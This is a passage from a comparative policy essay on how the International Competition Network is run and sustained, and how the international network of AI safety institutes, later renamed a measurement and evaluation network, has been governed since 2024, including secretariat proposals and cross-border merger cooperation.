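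Agencies seem content with this arrangement. In the 2022 survey, nearly all of those that replied thought the ICN's virtual structure was flexible and robust enough, although some wanted the Secretariat's support roles to be more clearly defined. Almost as many, 96 per cent, wanted the ICN to work actively with other international organisations, and they named the OECD's committee most often. Their most common reason was to save resources and avoid duplicating work.

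## Why do agencies keep contributing, and what would make them stop?

An agency can approve of the ICN without committing any staff, but contributing takes staff away from its cases. Because anyone can download ICN texts free of charge, an agency could leave the writing to others and still use the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new chapter on market definition would take 200 working days to write and would save each of 140 agencies ten days of research. The agencies would save 1,400 days in total, so the chapter is worth writing. But an agency that wrote it alone would spend 200 days to save ten. If ten agencies shared the work equally, each would still spend 20 days to save ten, and would do better to leave the work to the other nine. Any network that gives its work away has this problem, which economists call free-riding.

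Some agencies volunteer all the same, so they must gain something from the work that they could not get by downloading it.

### What contributors gain

Hollman and Kovacic think that newer agencies take part to gain practical knowledge. Copying another country's statute teaches them little about how to apply it. Read literally, for example, the main American competition statute bans every contract that restrains trade, and almost every contract does. A newcomer can't learn from the text that American courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. An experienced colleague can explain this and much else that nobody has written down.

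Older agencies gain more from cooperation on cases. They often need evidence from abroad, and they want to avoid contradicting a foreign authority's conclusions about the same merger. Coppola says that contacts made through the ICN have made it easier to start cooperating on a case. She also reports that many members valued writing a text at least as much as the text itself, because small teams debate every point and learn how other countries work.

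Yoshizawa cites another motive from the work of the economists Dewatripont and Legros. A country that stops its own firms from building monopolies may weaken them against foreign rivals whose governments are more lenient, so it has an interest in persuading other countries to be equally strict. Large economies may also see an international forum as a chance to spread the standards they prefer.

For its 2022 review, the ICN asked members what they gained from the network. The most common answers were knowledge and recommended practices, which are free to anyone. But an agency has to take part to build relationships with other agencies (the third most common answer), influence best practices (fifth) or strengthen cooperation (sixth).

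An agency does not always have to write anything to get these benefits. Its officials can meet foreign colleagues just by attending a workshop, so the benefits better explain why agencies attend than why they help write documents.

### Attending and writing

The 2022 survey has separate figures for each kind of participation.

| Activity | Members taking part always or frequently | Members taking part seldom or never | Outside advisors taking part always or frequently |
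|---|---|---|---|
| Online seminars | 72% | 7% | 67% |
| Workshops | 65% | 9% | 46% |
| Working-group and project calls | 55% | 17% | 65% |
| Writing texts and other work products | 43% | 40% | 35% |
| Drawing up work plans | 38% | 44% | 26% |

Agencies participate less as the work becomes more demanding, which is consistent with many of them leaving the writing to others. The survey's figures on barriers suggest that about 76 agencies answered, in which case some 33 of them often helped to write texts. The agencies that did not answer probably wrote less. If so, roughly a quarter of the ICN's 142 members did most of the drafting.

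However, some of the others may have had little chance to help. Several agencies complained that a project often starts with a small drafting team and that everyone else sees the text only at the end, with a short deadline for comments. They wanted working groups to choose more project leaders and drafters who are not co-chairs, and to offer smaller tasks to agencies with less time. Other agencies thought that inactive members might join in if asked directly.

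Most agencies (68 per cent) also said that something kept them from taking a greater part in working groups. Of the 52 responses that identified these barriers, 38 (73 per cent) cited too few resources. Difficult time zones were a barrier for 29 per cent, and 21 per cent mentioned other priorities, nearly always because resources were short. Only two agencies (4 per cent) thought that the work had little practical relevance.

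An agency is therefore more likely to stop contributing because it has no staff to spare than because it dislikes the work. This conclusion applies mainly to the agencies that answered the survey. Some of the others may have ignored it because they found the ICN irrelevant.

Attendance at the annual conference is a rough indication of how engaged the least vocal agencies are. Coppola reports that 50 of 87 member jurisdictions attended in 2004 and 92 of 103 in 2011. Just over 90 jurisdictions sent people to Edinburgh in 2025, although the membership had grown to about 130 by 2022. The share attending therefore fell from almost nine in ten in 2011 to about seven in ten in 2025. Figures for single years are imprecise because a conference's location affects who can travel to it, but the ICN has clearly gained members since 2011 without attracting many more jurisdictions to its main event.

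### A decision every year

Hollman and Kovacic compare competition agencies to shareholders who decide each year whether to "buy, sell, or hold" their stakes in the ICN, the OECD and UNCTAD. An agency can reduce its stake by cutting its funding, sending junior officials instead of its head, moving its best people off ICN projects or no longer attending. Political appointees run many agencies and are under pressure to bring cases. When budgets shrink, foreign meetings are easy to cut.

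One agency's decision about whether to keep contributing can influence another's. If agency heads stay away, meetings fill up with officials who cannot speak for their institutions. If the best drafters leave, the texts get worse, and the remaining agencies have less reason to stay. Hollman and Kovacic consider the loss of senior officials and good staff a sign that a network is nearing its end.

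They expected the ICN to have less time than its rivals to recover if members lost interest. After a year of this, the OECD's competition committee would still have staff, a budget and dates for its next meetings, while the ICN would have a website and some unfinished drafts.

Hollman and Kovacic conclude that the ICN has to keep producing visible results so that agencies see a benefit from the staff they have lent and agree to lend more. Not every text has to be important. They compare a network to a film studio, which can make some small films as long as it has a few hits. The merger practices were the ICN's first major success. The annual conference gives every working group a yearly deadline.

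The ICN's history fits this account but has not tested the prediction of a sudden fall, because the whole network has never stopped work at once. When the group on dominant firms was deadlocked, and when the promotion team lost most of its members, the other groups carried on.

The pressure for visible results also encourages agencies to produce work that may go unused. In 2011, when the ICN was ten years old, Coppola wrote that a significant portion of its work went unused. In the 2022 survey, some respondents wanted working groups to put quality ahead of quantity. An agency can present a new text at a conference, but it gets little credit for finding out whether anyone used an old one. This may be one reason why the ICN has struggled to staff its promotion team.

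### Does growth make agreement harder?

Yoshizawa explains the ICN's limits differently. Research suggests that countries adopt similar policies more easily when they resemble one another in culture, wealth and institutions. But as the ICN succeeds, it attracts a wider range of countries, which makes it harder to agree on new standards. He thought that the network had done well in its first decade partly because it had begun with relatively easy subjects, and that it might struggle to agree on further practices.

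The ICN left some subjects off its agenda altogether, including export cartels, in which firms raise prices only for foreign buyers. The firms' own country gains at other countries' expense, so its government may not want to stop them. The WTO's working group discussed export cartels and found them highly controversial.

The network's later work supports only part of his prediction. Members have since agreed on recommended practices for investigations and launched the framework on fair procedure. Coppola and colleagues list procedural fairness among the harder subjects that the ICN could take on only after its members had learned to trust one another.

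The ICN has also lowered its aims where members differ most. Yoshizawa reports that in its plan for its second decade, it sought recommended practices where differences were narrow and "informed divergence" where they were wide. Under informed divergence, members try to understand and respect the reasons their laws differ, without choosing a single best rule. An agency that would have to oppose a common standard can still join such a discussion. This is a sensible way to keep a varied membership together, though it produces less convergence.

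### Dependence on a few rich agencies

Hollman and Kovacic write that "the ICN would collapse" without the resources of the wealthier jurisdictions. They name the most notable of those with well-staffed agencies and active enforcement: Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The US FTC shows how much one agency can contribute. By 2020, according to Coppola and colleagues, it had led three working groups, as well as the ICN's work on implementation and the training videos. It had also led or co-led the drafting of recommended practices on merger procedure, merger analysis, dominance and investigations, and organised and co-hosted seven workshops. Coppola and colleagues call this a "major resource commitment" and say that successive heads of the agency supported it.

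The burden has since spread a little. The seven-agency team that ran the Secretariat in 2025–26 included authorities from Italy, Singapore and South Africa, which are not among the eleven. This makes the ICN less dependent on any one agency. But all of the seven except South Africa's come from rich countries, so a budget crisis that hit many rich countries together would still threaten the network.

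Poorer agencies have some influence too, because common standards are more useful when more countries take part. A small agency that can follow only one international body may choose the OECD or UNCTAD, and the ICN then loses a participant and some of its claim to speak for the world's authorities. In 2011 Hollman and Kovacic urged the ICN to work out what its operation cost and who was paying. Without those figures, members cannot easily see how much they would have to replace if a large contributor left.

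### Whose standards are they?

Agencies that do most of the work also have the best chance to shape the result. Critics of regulators' networks have long argued that they help strong states export their rules to weaker ones. Coppola, herself an FTC official, accepts there may be some truth in this. She observes that every part of the American and EU merger systems conformed to the merger practices as worded. In her 2011 research, 22 of 87 members followed all four practices she examined. Most of the 22 were European, and many had large economies and long experience.

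But the EU had to change its own law to reach that position. Its 2003 merger reform abolished a filing deadline and the rule that firms must have a binding agreement before filing, and it cited the ICN practice on timing. Germany, Italy, South Korea and Spain were also important members of the group that wrote the practices, even though their laws or procedures did not yet match them.

Members have also rejected ICN advice. Israel's competition authority, a founding member, spent several years studying its past cases to decide whether to drop its market-share test for merger filings. It found that without the test, too many potentially harmful mergers would have escaped notification. It kept the test because it could not review mergers that firms did not have to notify.

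A smaller agency once delayed the practices themselves by objecting to some of the wording when the members were about to adopt them. The network waited until the following year and amended the text. Coppola takes this as evidence that a dissenting agency has considerable power. Under the 2025 rules, one objector cannot block the Steering Group, so a small agency might now need allies. And these cases show only that agencies outside the inner circle can resist a proposal, which is easier than writing one.

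The complaint also concerns leadership posts. By Yoshizawa's count, developed jurisdictions held 11 of the 15 co-chair places in 2012, including two held by American agencies. The ICN has tried several remedies. It created a vice-chair for outreach in 2007, and the first holder, David Lewis of South Africa, concentrated on newer agencies. It later required working-group leaders to rotate. Its Bridging Project pairs new agencies with established ones, and the 2025 rules encourage some turnover on the Steering Group.

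Rotating the co-chair seats can give a small agency a title, but not the staff to do the work. If its only international official also handles merger cases, a co-chair from a larger agency will probably still write the first draft. Paying for another official would help more than another rule about seats, but the ICN has little money to give.

Another criticism is that regulators' networks escape democratic control, because officials jointly make rules that no parliament has approved. The usual answer is that ICN standards are not binding. Coppola thinks this answer has weakened because the ICN has begun to lobby directly for reforms that follow its advice, and she asks whether the standards might become non-binding "only in theory". A government that lets its officials spend time on voluntary advice might be less willing to do so if the advice began to look like law.

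### Too many business advisors?

Members have also worried about the outside advisors. Hollman and Kovacic repeatedly heard, especially from agencies in countries new to market economies, that the ICN needed more academics and consumer representatives to balance the company lawyers, but thought the merger working group would have achieved far less without the lawyers.

The ICN's method of choosing advisors creates a second bias, because national authorities nominate most of them. Kovacic, who followed the process closely as vice-chair for outreach, knew of cases where an authority seemed to have rejected a candidate for being too critical of its work. The advisors may therefore be closer to business and less critical of the authorities than a representative sample of experts would be.

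The problem persisted in 2022. About a third of the agencies that described how they chose advisors had a formal application process with set criteria. The rest used less formal methods, such as accepting anyone interested or approaching people they already knew. Respondents still wanted more academics, consumer groups and judges, although they also wanted more people from business.

None of the barriers members named in the survey concerned domination by large agencies or business. This is mildly reassuring, but an agency that distrusted the ICN would have been less likely to fill in its questionnaire.

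### How the ICN reviews itself

The ICN has no permanent planning staff, so its members have carried out a large review about every five years. Kovacic drafted the proposal for the first, and Fingleton launched it as chair in 2010. According to Coppola and colleagues, it included interviews with almost every member and comments from more than 70 outside advisors. It led the ICN to create more leadership positions and rotate working-group leaders. In 2015 Mundt surveyed members and advisors again to check progress, and in 2020 he began the review that the ICN published in 2022.

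Respondents to that last review were broadly content with the virtual structure. Their suggestions mostly concerned wider participation, especially leadership roles for agencies willing and able to take them. Several of their proposals resemble parts of the 2025 rules.

| Proposal in the 2022 review | Position under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Add a fourth co-chair to working groups | Each group may have up to four |
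| Set term limits or rotate all posts | The chair may serve two terms of two years; co-chairs serve three years |
| Give the Secretariat defined support roles | The rules list its duties and allow several agencies to share them |
| Open leadership to more agencies | The Steering Group should aim to include up to three that did not serve in the previous term |
| Consider coordinators for communications and funding | The rules create neither post |

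Members can evidently change how the network runs without a central staff to plan the changes, although turning the latest recommendations into rules took three years. The review also depended on volunteers from established agencies, so even the ICN's efforts to involve more agencies took up those volunteers' time.

### Shocks: a pandemic, new leaders and absent powers

The ICN already did most of its work by telephone and e-mail when the pandemic stopped travel in 2020. It moved quickly to video calls, held its annual conference online and issued a statement on competition during and after the crisis. Of the agencies that answered the survey, 96 per cent rated the statement timely and useful. In 2021 the promotion team replaced the usual days of meetings with short workshop sessions spread over several weeks.

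The ICN said in 2022 that participation had never been higher, but its review contains no earlier figures to support the claim. Members liked the savings from online events and asked for more of them, but warned that too many would tire people. Several said that no online workshop could fully replace meeting in person. Members said workshops and the annual conference did the most of any part of the ICN to strengthen cooperation, because people who have met trust each other more readily. The network could therefore keep working during a pause in travel, but permanently ending in-person meetings would remove one of the main reasons to contribute.

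The ICN has also survived both short and long chairmanships. At least four people led it in its first twelve years: Konrad von Finckenstein and Sheridan Scott of Canada, Lewis, and Fingleton. Canada's steady secretarial help must have made these changes easier. Mundt's long chairmanship ended in 2025, at about the same time as the ICN's main administrators changed, but the network kept to its usual timetable over the following year.

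In 2011, China's agencies were the most notable absentees from the ICN and had not said whether they intended to join, although China was already a member of UNCTAD and an observer at the OECD's competition committee. Hollman and Kovacic thought China's participation would be important to the ICN's future, but the ICN grew quickly without it. That growth offers only limited reassurance about what would happen if a member left, because the ICN loses no staff when an agency never joins.

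An American withdrawal would be a harder test. The posts held by American agencies in 2025 and 2026 suggest a smaller role in one area but no general retreat. The FTC has left the promotion team but is on the Secretariat team, and the Department of Justice helps chair the framework on agency procedures. The lists of posts do not show how much time an agency gives to each one, so American agencies could be doing less work while keeping the same posts.

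If the FTC left, other agencies could probably take over its administrative work, as the Italian-led team took over Canada's. The FTC officials' long experience of drafting recommended practices would be harder to replace.

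## How is the network of AI safety institutes run, and what has happened to it since 2024?

The ICN has not yet had to operate without its American members, but the AI institutes' network has had a partial test of this. The United States led the network when it launched in November 2024. Within about a year, the US government had renamed its own institute, given it a new mandate and handed leadership of the network to the United Kingdom. The United States is still a member, and the network published its first detailed guidance in July 2026.

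### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that studies and tests the most advanced AI systems, so that a government does not have to rely on what developers tell it. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the institutes do research, test models with the companies that make them, and write guidance for government and industry.

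The tests are known as evaluations. Before a company releases a new model, an institute might give it a hundred tasks that a computer criminal would need to complete, such as finding a way into a copy of a hospital's network, and count its successes. The count depends partly on how the testers word the tasks and how many attempts they allow. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is, much as two competition authorities can disagree about the same merger.

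The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Britain. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. The institutes started with very different resources. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank's 2024 comparison, put the British institute's initial funding at £100 million. The American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and depended on Congress for more.

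The members' powers also differ. The EU's AI Office, which represents the Union in the network, enforces the EU's AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. A shared testing method could therefore become part of a legal duty in Europe but remain optional elsewhere. CSIS saw this as a reason for the United States to take part, because the AI Office was about to write codes of practice that would apply mostly to American companies, and it might draw on the network's work.

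### From Seoul to San Francisco

Some accounts date the network to May 2024 and others to November. In May, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the network there. The signatories suggested that institutes might coordinate research, share information or develop tests together, but they set no specific goals or procedures. In September, Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed the first ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, would take part only through the EU.

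The ten members formally launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), sets out plans to advance research on the risks and capabilities of AI, develop common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret test results, and help countries at all levels of development take part. It does not mention a chair, secretariat, budget, decision-making process or way for other countries to join.

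The ICN's founders put their decision about a secretariat in writing, but the AI institutes wrote nothing comparable in their mission statement. No published decision for or against a secretariat has been found from the launch or later meetings. The members may have decided privately, or they may never have discussed it.

Just before the network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They called it "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". They thought this left members free to choose a structure, but that a more formal structure would make them feel more responsible for the network.

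The launch brought in money, though apparently not for running the network. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency that houses the American institute, puts the total at more than $11 million. Almost all of it came from two sources. According to the trade association SIIA, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. The US Agency for International Development allocated $3.8 million to AI safety projects in partner countries. Both sums were for particular projects, so neither would have paid for someone to keep the network's records.

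### Who does the work?

The United States led the network for its first year. In July 2025 the members' directors met in Vancouver, alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In an interview afterwards, the head of the South Korean institute said that the members had agreed to keep working together although their governments' policies were diverging, and that the United Kingdom would take over leadership after November (Yoo, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, 2025).

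The handover took place at the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, names Britain "Network Coordinator" but gives little detail about the duties. The British institute later called itself coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, but no published rule confirms this or explains how the members choose a successor.

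Members lead individual projects, as they do in the ICN. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that Australia and Canada jointly led the writing of a research agenda on AI-generated content, which the network published for the Vancouver meeting. Singapore and the United Kingdom each led one half of a joint testing exercise. Australia contributed to both halves with specialists from its national science agency, a university and two other organisations outside the department. Using outside specialists can help a small national team do more, but much of the experience stays with those specialists.

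The table compares how the two networks carry out the same functions. "None known" means the AI network's members do not appear to have published any arrangement.

| Function | AI institutes' network | ICN |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The United States, then the United Kingdom as coordinator | A chair elected for two years |
| Secretariat | None known; the coordinator presumably does some of the work | A team of member agencies with written duties |
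| Decisions | No known rules | Consensus, under written rules |
| New members | No known procedure; still ten members | Open to any competition authority |
| Projects | One or two institutes lead each | Working groups with up to four co-chairs |
| Meetings | Mostly alongside AI conferences and summits | An annual conference and workshops hosted by members |
| Money | No known common fund | Voluntary contributions and hosts' spending |
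| Records | Spread over members' websites | A central website |

Members that meet alongside a conference don't have to organise a large event themselves, and many of their researchers would be going to ICML anyway. But the network then has to schedule its meetings around other people's events, as the ICN's Steering Group did when it met in Paris.

Attendance may also be uneven. The Australian department's list of members represented in Vancouver names nine, all except Kenya. One absence proves little, and Kenya was still on the membership list in July 2026. But Kenya's participation matters because it is the only African member, and one of the network's four founding aims was to involve countries at all levels of development.

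The network's records are harder to follow than the ICN's because they are spread among its members. Canada's government publishes the mission statement, Australia's has an account of the Vancouver meeting, and Britain's announced the new name. The first guidance is on the Singapore institute's website. If a member closes its institute or redesigns its website, part of the network's history could disappear unless another member has kept a copy.

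### How "safety" left the name

The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had also renamed the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on AI measurement. It became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Britain also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

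These changes led to a dispute over the network's own name. The South Korean director told Yoo that members had discussed a new name in Vancouver, after the British and American changes, but some had objected and the proposal had failed. Less than five months later, the members agreed to drop "safety" and call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sometimes shortened to NAAIMES. The public accounts don't name the objectors or explain why they changed their minds.

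The members confirmed the network's new name at their San Diego meeting, in the week before 9 December 2025, according to the British press release. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Later texts use the new names for earlier events, which can make the date of the change confusing. In February 2026, for example, NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, when the American institute was still called the AI Safety Institute.

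The British government presented the change as a closer focus on the science of measurement. The American government was more open about its political aims. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that CAISI would continue to argue for US interests in the network.

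Such aims are not unusual. CSIS had urged the previous administration to use the network to extend American leadership, and ICN members also try to spread the standards they prefer. But these aims make the network's position more delicate. Singapore's and Canada's institutes, which still have "safety" in their names, work alongside an American partner whose government has dropped the word. A narrower subject probably makes cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to count a model's correct answers.

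### The first guidance

The members looked for points of agreement at the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 they published eight, along with five unsettled questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose when a detailed account of a test could help someone misuse the model.

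UK AISI promised more detailed guidance later that year, and the network completed it in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises independent organisations that test AI models. It covers evaluations in which a computer program, often another AI model, marks the answers.

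Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models is better at graduate-level chemistry. Under the guidance, the evaluator should first define the skill precisely and check that the questions measure it. The evaluator must mark both models' answers the same way, but may need to word the questions differently for each model if the aim is to find out the best that each can do. Otherwise the result might show only that the wording suited one model better. The evaluator should also compare a sample of the automatic marks with marks given by people.

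The AI network's first guidance resembles the practical guides that the ICN writes for investigators, and like them it is voluntary. It took twenty months to produce, while ICN members approved their first texts eleven months after the ICN's launch, although the AI network published the research agenda and test results in the meantime. The comparison is rough, because competition officials already had decades of case experience when they began, while researchers are still working out how to test AI models.

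The guidance does not cover how to write new tests, interpret results, try to break a model's safeguards or find out how a model tends to behave when given a choice. It also excludes most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The members may return to these subjects, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. The ICN also started with an easier subject, merger filings. But the AI network's members have less time than the ICN did, because the harder subjects include some of the most dangerous things that AI systems can do.

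The guidance also shows how much a member can influence the network without leading it. It builds on a draft that NIST had already written and repeatedly refers readers to that draft for more detail. NIST had claimed in February that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The guidance also recommends British and Singaporean testing software. As in the ICN, members that have already done the work domestically supply much of the common text.

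By July, other members had addressed three of the five unsettled questions from February. Singapore's institute published an article on testing whole AI products rather than the models inside them, Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. A coordinator can evidently divide up the work and get it finished on time, at least in the first year and with willing members.

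### Proposals for a secretariat

Several outside experts wanted the network to have a firmer structure from the start. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a secretariat in which the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold permanent places, and one to three other members would rotate through temporary ones. A joint fund would help pay for the secretariat and support members that could not otherwise afford to join working groups. The network might later add a clearing house for institutes to exchange information.

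Adan and colleagues call part of this secretariat permanent, but its staff would represent their own countries. This would make it more like the ICN's member-run team than the OECD's staff, except that two members could keep their places indefinitely.

*Safer together*, an article published by the OECD's AI policy website before the San Francisco launch, also called for a central coordinating body. Its jobs would include organising meetings, supporting working groups, raising money and managing admissions. ICN members divide most of these jobs among themselves. The article compares three ways of setting up the body, and the table adds the proposal by Adan and colleagues.

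| Form of secretariat | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Members take turns, as in the G7 | Work and influence are shared | Priorities shift and knowledge is lost at each handover |
| Permanent office in one member country | Stable staff can plan for the long term | The host may dominate, and others may lose interest |
| Permanent office within the UN or the OECD | A neutral host with wide reach and regular funding | Slow procedures, and less attention to the most advanced AI |
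| Small core with permanent and rotating places | The core keeps its experience while others take turns | The largest institutes gain a lasting advantage |

The drawback in the last row is an inference, but Adan and colleagues evidently saw the risk. They wanted other members and observers to have ways to contribute so that the secretariat would not take over the decisions.

An international committee on AI standards already has a national host. The committee is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *US launches international AI safety network with global partners* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), ANSI provides the committee's secretariat, an American chairs it, and the committee was responsible for 33 published standards by late 2024. This shows that one country's standards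 body can provide a secretariat for years without driving other countries away. But the committee works within an organisation that has its own rules and central staff, and the AI institutes' network does not.

CSIS was more concerned with what the members wanted to achieve. It warned that cooperation would take staff time and perhaps money, and that the few officials who understood AI already had to cover the G7, the UN, the OECD and other forums. It urged the members to agree on goals, deadlines and specific results, and to decide what kind of leadership they needed to reach them. Without such goals, a secretariat could easily add to the number of meetings those officials had to attend.

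### The case against one

The network is small enough to manage without a central staff. A coordinator has only nine other members to consult, whereas the ICN had 142 members in 2022. The British institute was also the best funded in CFG's comparison, so it could probably spare people for the work more easily than most. This argument would be weaker if the network admitted many more countries or a less well-funded institute became coordinator.

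Another argument is political. Under the proposal by Adan and colleagues, the United States would probably have had a permanent place in the secretariat when its government changed course in 2025. The other members would then have had to accept the new American priorities in the secretariat or try to remove the network's most powerful member from it. Because no such place existed, the members could pass the leadership to Britain while the United States remained a member. A formal charter built around "safety" might also have given the US government a reason to leave, though this is speculation.

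The network changed its focus under pressure from changes in British and American government policy. Its leadership changed at about the same time, and one objection to rotating leadership is that it lets the network's purpose drift. But the rotation can hardly have caused the change of focus, since members were already discussing a new name in July 2025, when the United States was still in charge. A permanent staff might have kept better records of the original aims, but it could not have stopped the governments that paid for it from changing those aims.

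The loss of knowledge when the coordinator changes is a more serious objection. The UK has not said publicly what it would hand over to the next coordinator, and the members have no shared public archive. The ICN had similar gaps in its records after twenty years. The AI network could avoid some of these gaps by appointing a record-keeper and publishing a short set of rules, without hiring permanent staff.

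### Competing plans in late 2026

Governments have since begun to discuss larger institutions. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call from the European Commission and the leaders and ministers of 21 countries for tighter control of the most advanced models. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that they wanted companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

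Among the network's members, Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission supported the call, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not sign it. A body that checked compliance would have a power the network lacks. It would also need inspectors or other staff, a much larger commitment than a secretariat for ten institutes.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration that gives the network a clearer role. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognises that existing networks, including NAAIMES, can help make testing methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. Of the network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed.

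The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Someone will have to design the format, chase late contributions and correct old entries, but the declaration does not assign this work to the network or anyone else. The ICN, which relies on borrowed staff, has struggled to keep its own compilations up to date.

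## Does joint work on live cases or AI tests need more central staff than written standards do?

A late reply from a foreign authority during a merger review may be worthless, because the law often gives officials only weeks or months to decide, whereas somebody can correct an outdated entry in an ICN compilation the next year. Those officials may also need to discuss companies' confidential papers, which isn't necessary when drafting a recommended practice. Testing a new AI model has similar requirements. The results matter most while the model is new, some of the questions have to stay secret, and the testers need common software and enough computing power to run it.

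The ICN's record mostly concerns written standards, so it offers little direct evidence about joint work on cases or tests. But competition authorities also cooperate on live cases, usually without central staff, and that cooperation is a closer parallel to joint AI testing.

### How authorities cooperate on one merger

The ICN supplies contact lists, standard forms and advice, and the officials handling a case deal directly with each other. Suppose the Canadian and German authorities both open a full review of the invented ventilator merger. The Canadian team asks the companies where else they have filed, then calls its German counterpart, using the contact list attached to the ICN's framework for merger cooperation.

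At this stage the two teams can usually discuss public information, their timetables and their general thinking, such as whether portable ventilators form a separate market. They normally cannot share what the companies have told them in confidence unless the companies sign a waiver, a written consent that lets particular authorities share the information with each other but not with the public. The ICN publishes a model waiver so that lawyers need not draft one for every deal.

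Suppose the German team has an internal sales report showing that most hospitals consider only two suppliers. It can discuss the report with the Canadian team if the company signs a waiver. Otherwise, the Canadians might never see this evidence and might reach a different conclusion. Companies often have good reason to sign, since contradictory decisions could harm them more than having to answer a few awkward questions. They may still refuse if they fear that one authority's doubts will influence the others.

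The teams then try to align their timetables. Each must meet its own legal deadlines, but both can ask the companies to file at about the same time. If the German review ended in March and the Canadian one in September, the German authority might accept the sale of one factory and the Canadian authority might later demand the sale of another. If the teams discuss remedies in the same month, they may find that selling one factory to one buyer would protect hospitals in both countries, though each authority still issues its own decision.

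This would also have let the twelfth authority, which demanded the sale of a factory after all the others had finished, raise its concerns in the spring. It could still have insisted on the sale, but the others would have known in time to look for a remedy that suited them all.

Cartel cases are harder because authorities may want to search offices in several countries on the same morning, before anyone can destroy evidence, and the suspects have little reason to help them share information. The main exception is a company that confesses in return for leniency, and the ICN has a waiver template for those cases too.

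### What authorities say gets in the way

The best evidence on case cooperation comes from two joint surveys by the ICN and the OECD. The ICN's Steering Group approved a project on the subject in April 2012, at about the time the OECD's Competition Committee decided to study it (ICN 2018). The two organisations sent a questionnaire to 120 agencies that July and received 57 replies, according to the OECD's *International Enforcement Co‑operation*. A second survey in 2019 drew 62 replies.

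All 54 members and participants of the OECD committee answered the survey in 2019, but only eight other ICN members did. The response rate that the OECD and ICN give implies that there were about 75 of these other members. More than half of the respondents were European. The results therefore describe the authorities most likely to have staff for international work, although the respondents' economies produce about 80 per cent of world output.

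Cooperation spread between the surveys. Among authorities that answered the question, the share with no experience of cooperating on a case fell from 31 per cent in 2007–12 to 9 per cent in 2012–18. The share that had cooperated on one to five cases rose from 37 to 52 per cent, but the share with more than five hardly changed, moving from 33 to 35 per cent, so many authorities had tried cooperation without making it routine. These figures exclude cooperation within regional bodies such as the European Union. Mergers were the most common subject of cooperation.

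The authorities also rated the obstacles to their cooperation, with between 29 and 34 of them rating each one. The last column of the table is an inference, since the survey did not ask about a central staff.

| Obstacle | Authorities rating it highly important | Could a central staff remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | 61% | No: governments would have to change their laws or sign agreements |
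| No waiver | 45% | Rarely: the company decides |
| Another authority's unwillingness | 39% | Rarely |
| Too little time or too few resources | 38% | Partly, by taking over some scheduling |
| Not knowing that another authority is involved | 35% | Often, if it could keep a list of open cases |
| Lack of trust | 30% | Partly, by arranging meetings |
| Reviews at different stages | 16% | Partly, by warning authorities early |
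| Time zones | 3% | Hardly necessary |

Casework is easier to schedule across time zones than writing standards, because two case teams can usually find an hour that suits both, while a working group with members on every continent cannot. Time zones were a common complaint about working groups in the ICN's 2022 review.

A central list of open cases would be useful, but legal limits on disclosure would be the most serious obstacle. Many authorities could not tell a central office about a secret cartel investigation without legal permission. The office would also need its own confidentiality waiver to help with the substance of a merger case, and two busy case teams would then have to keep it informed.

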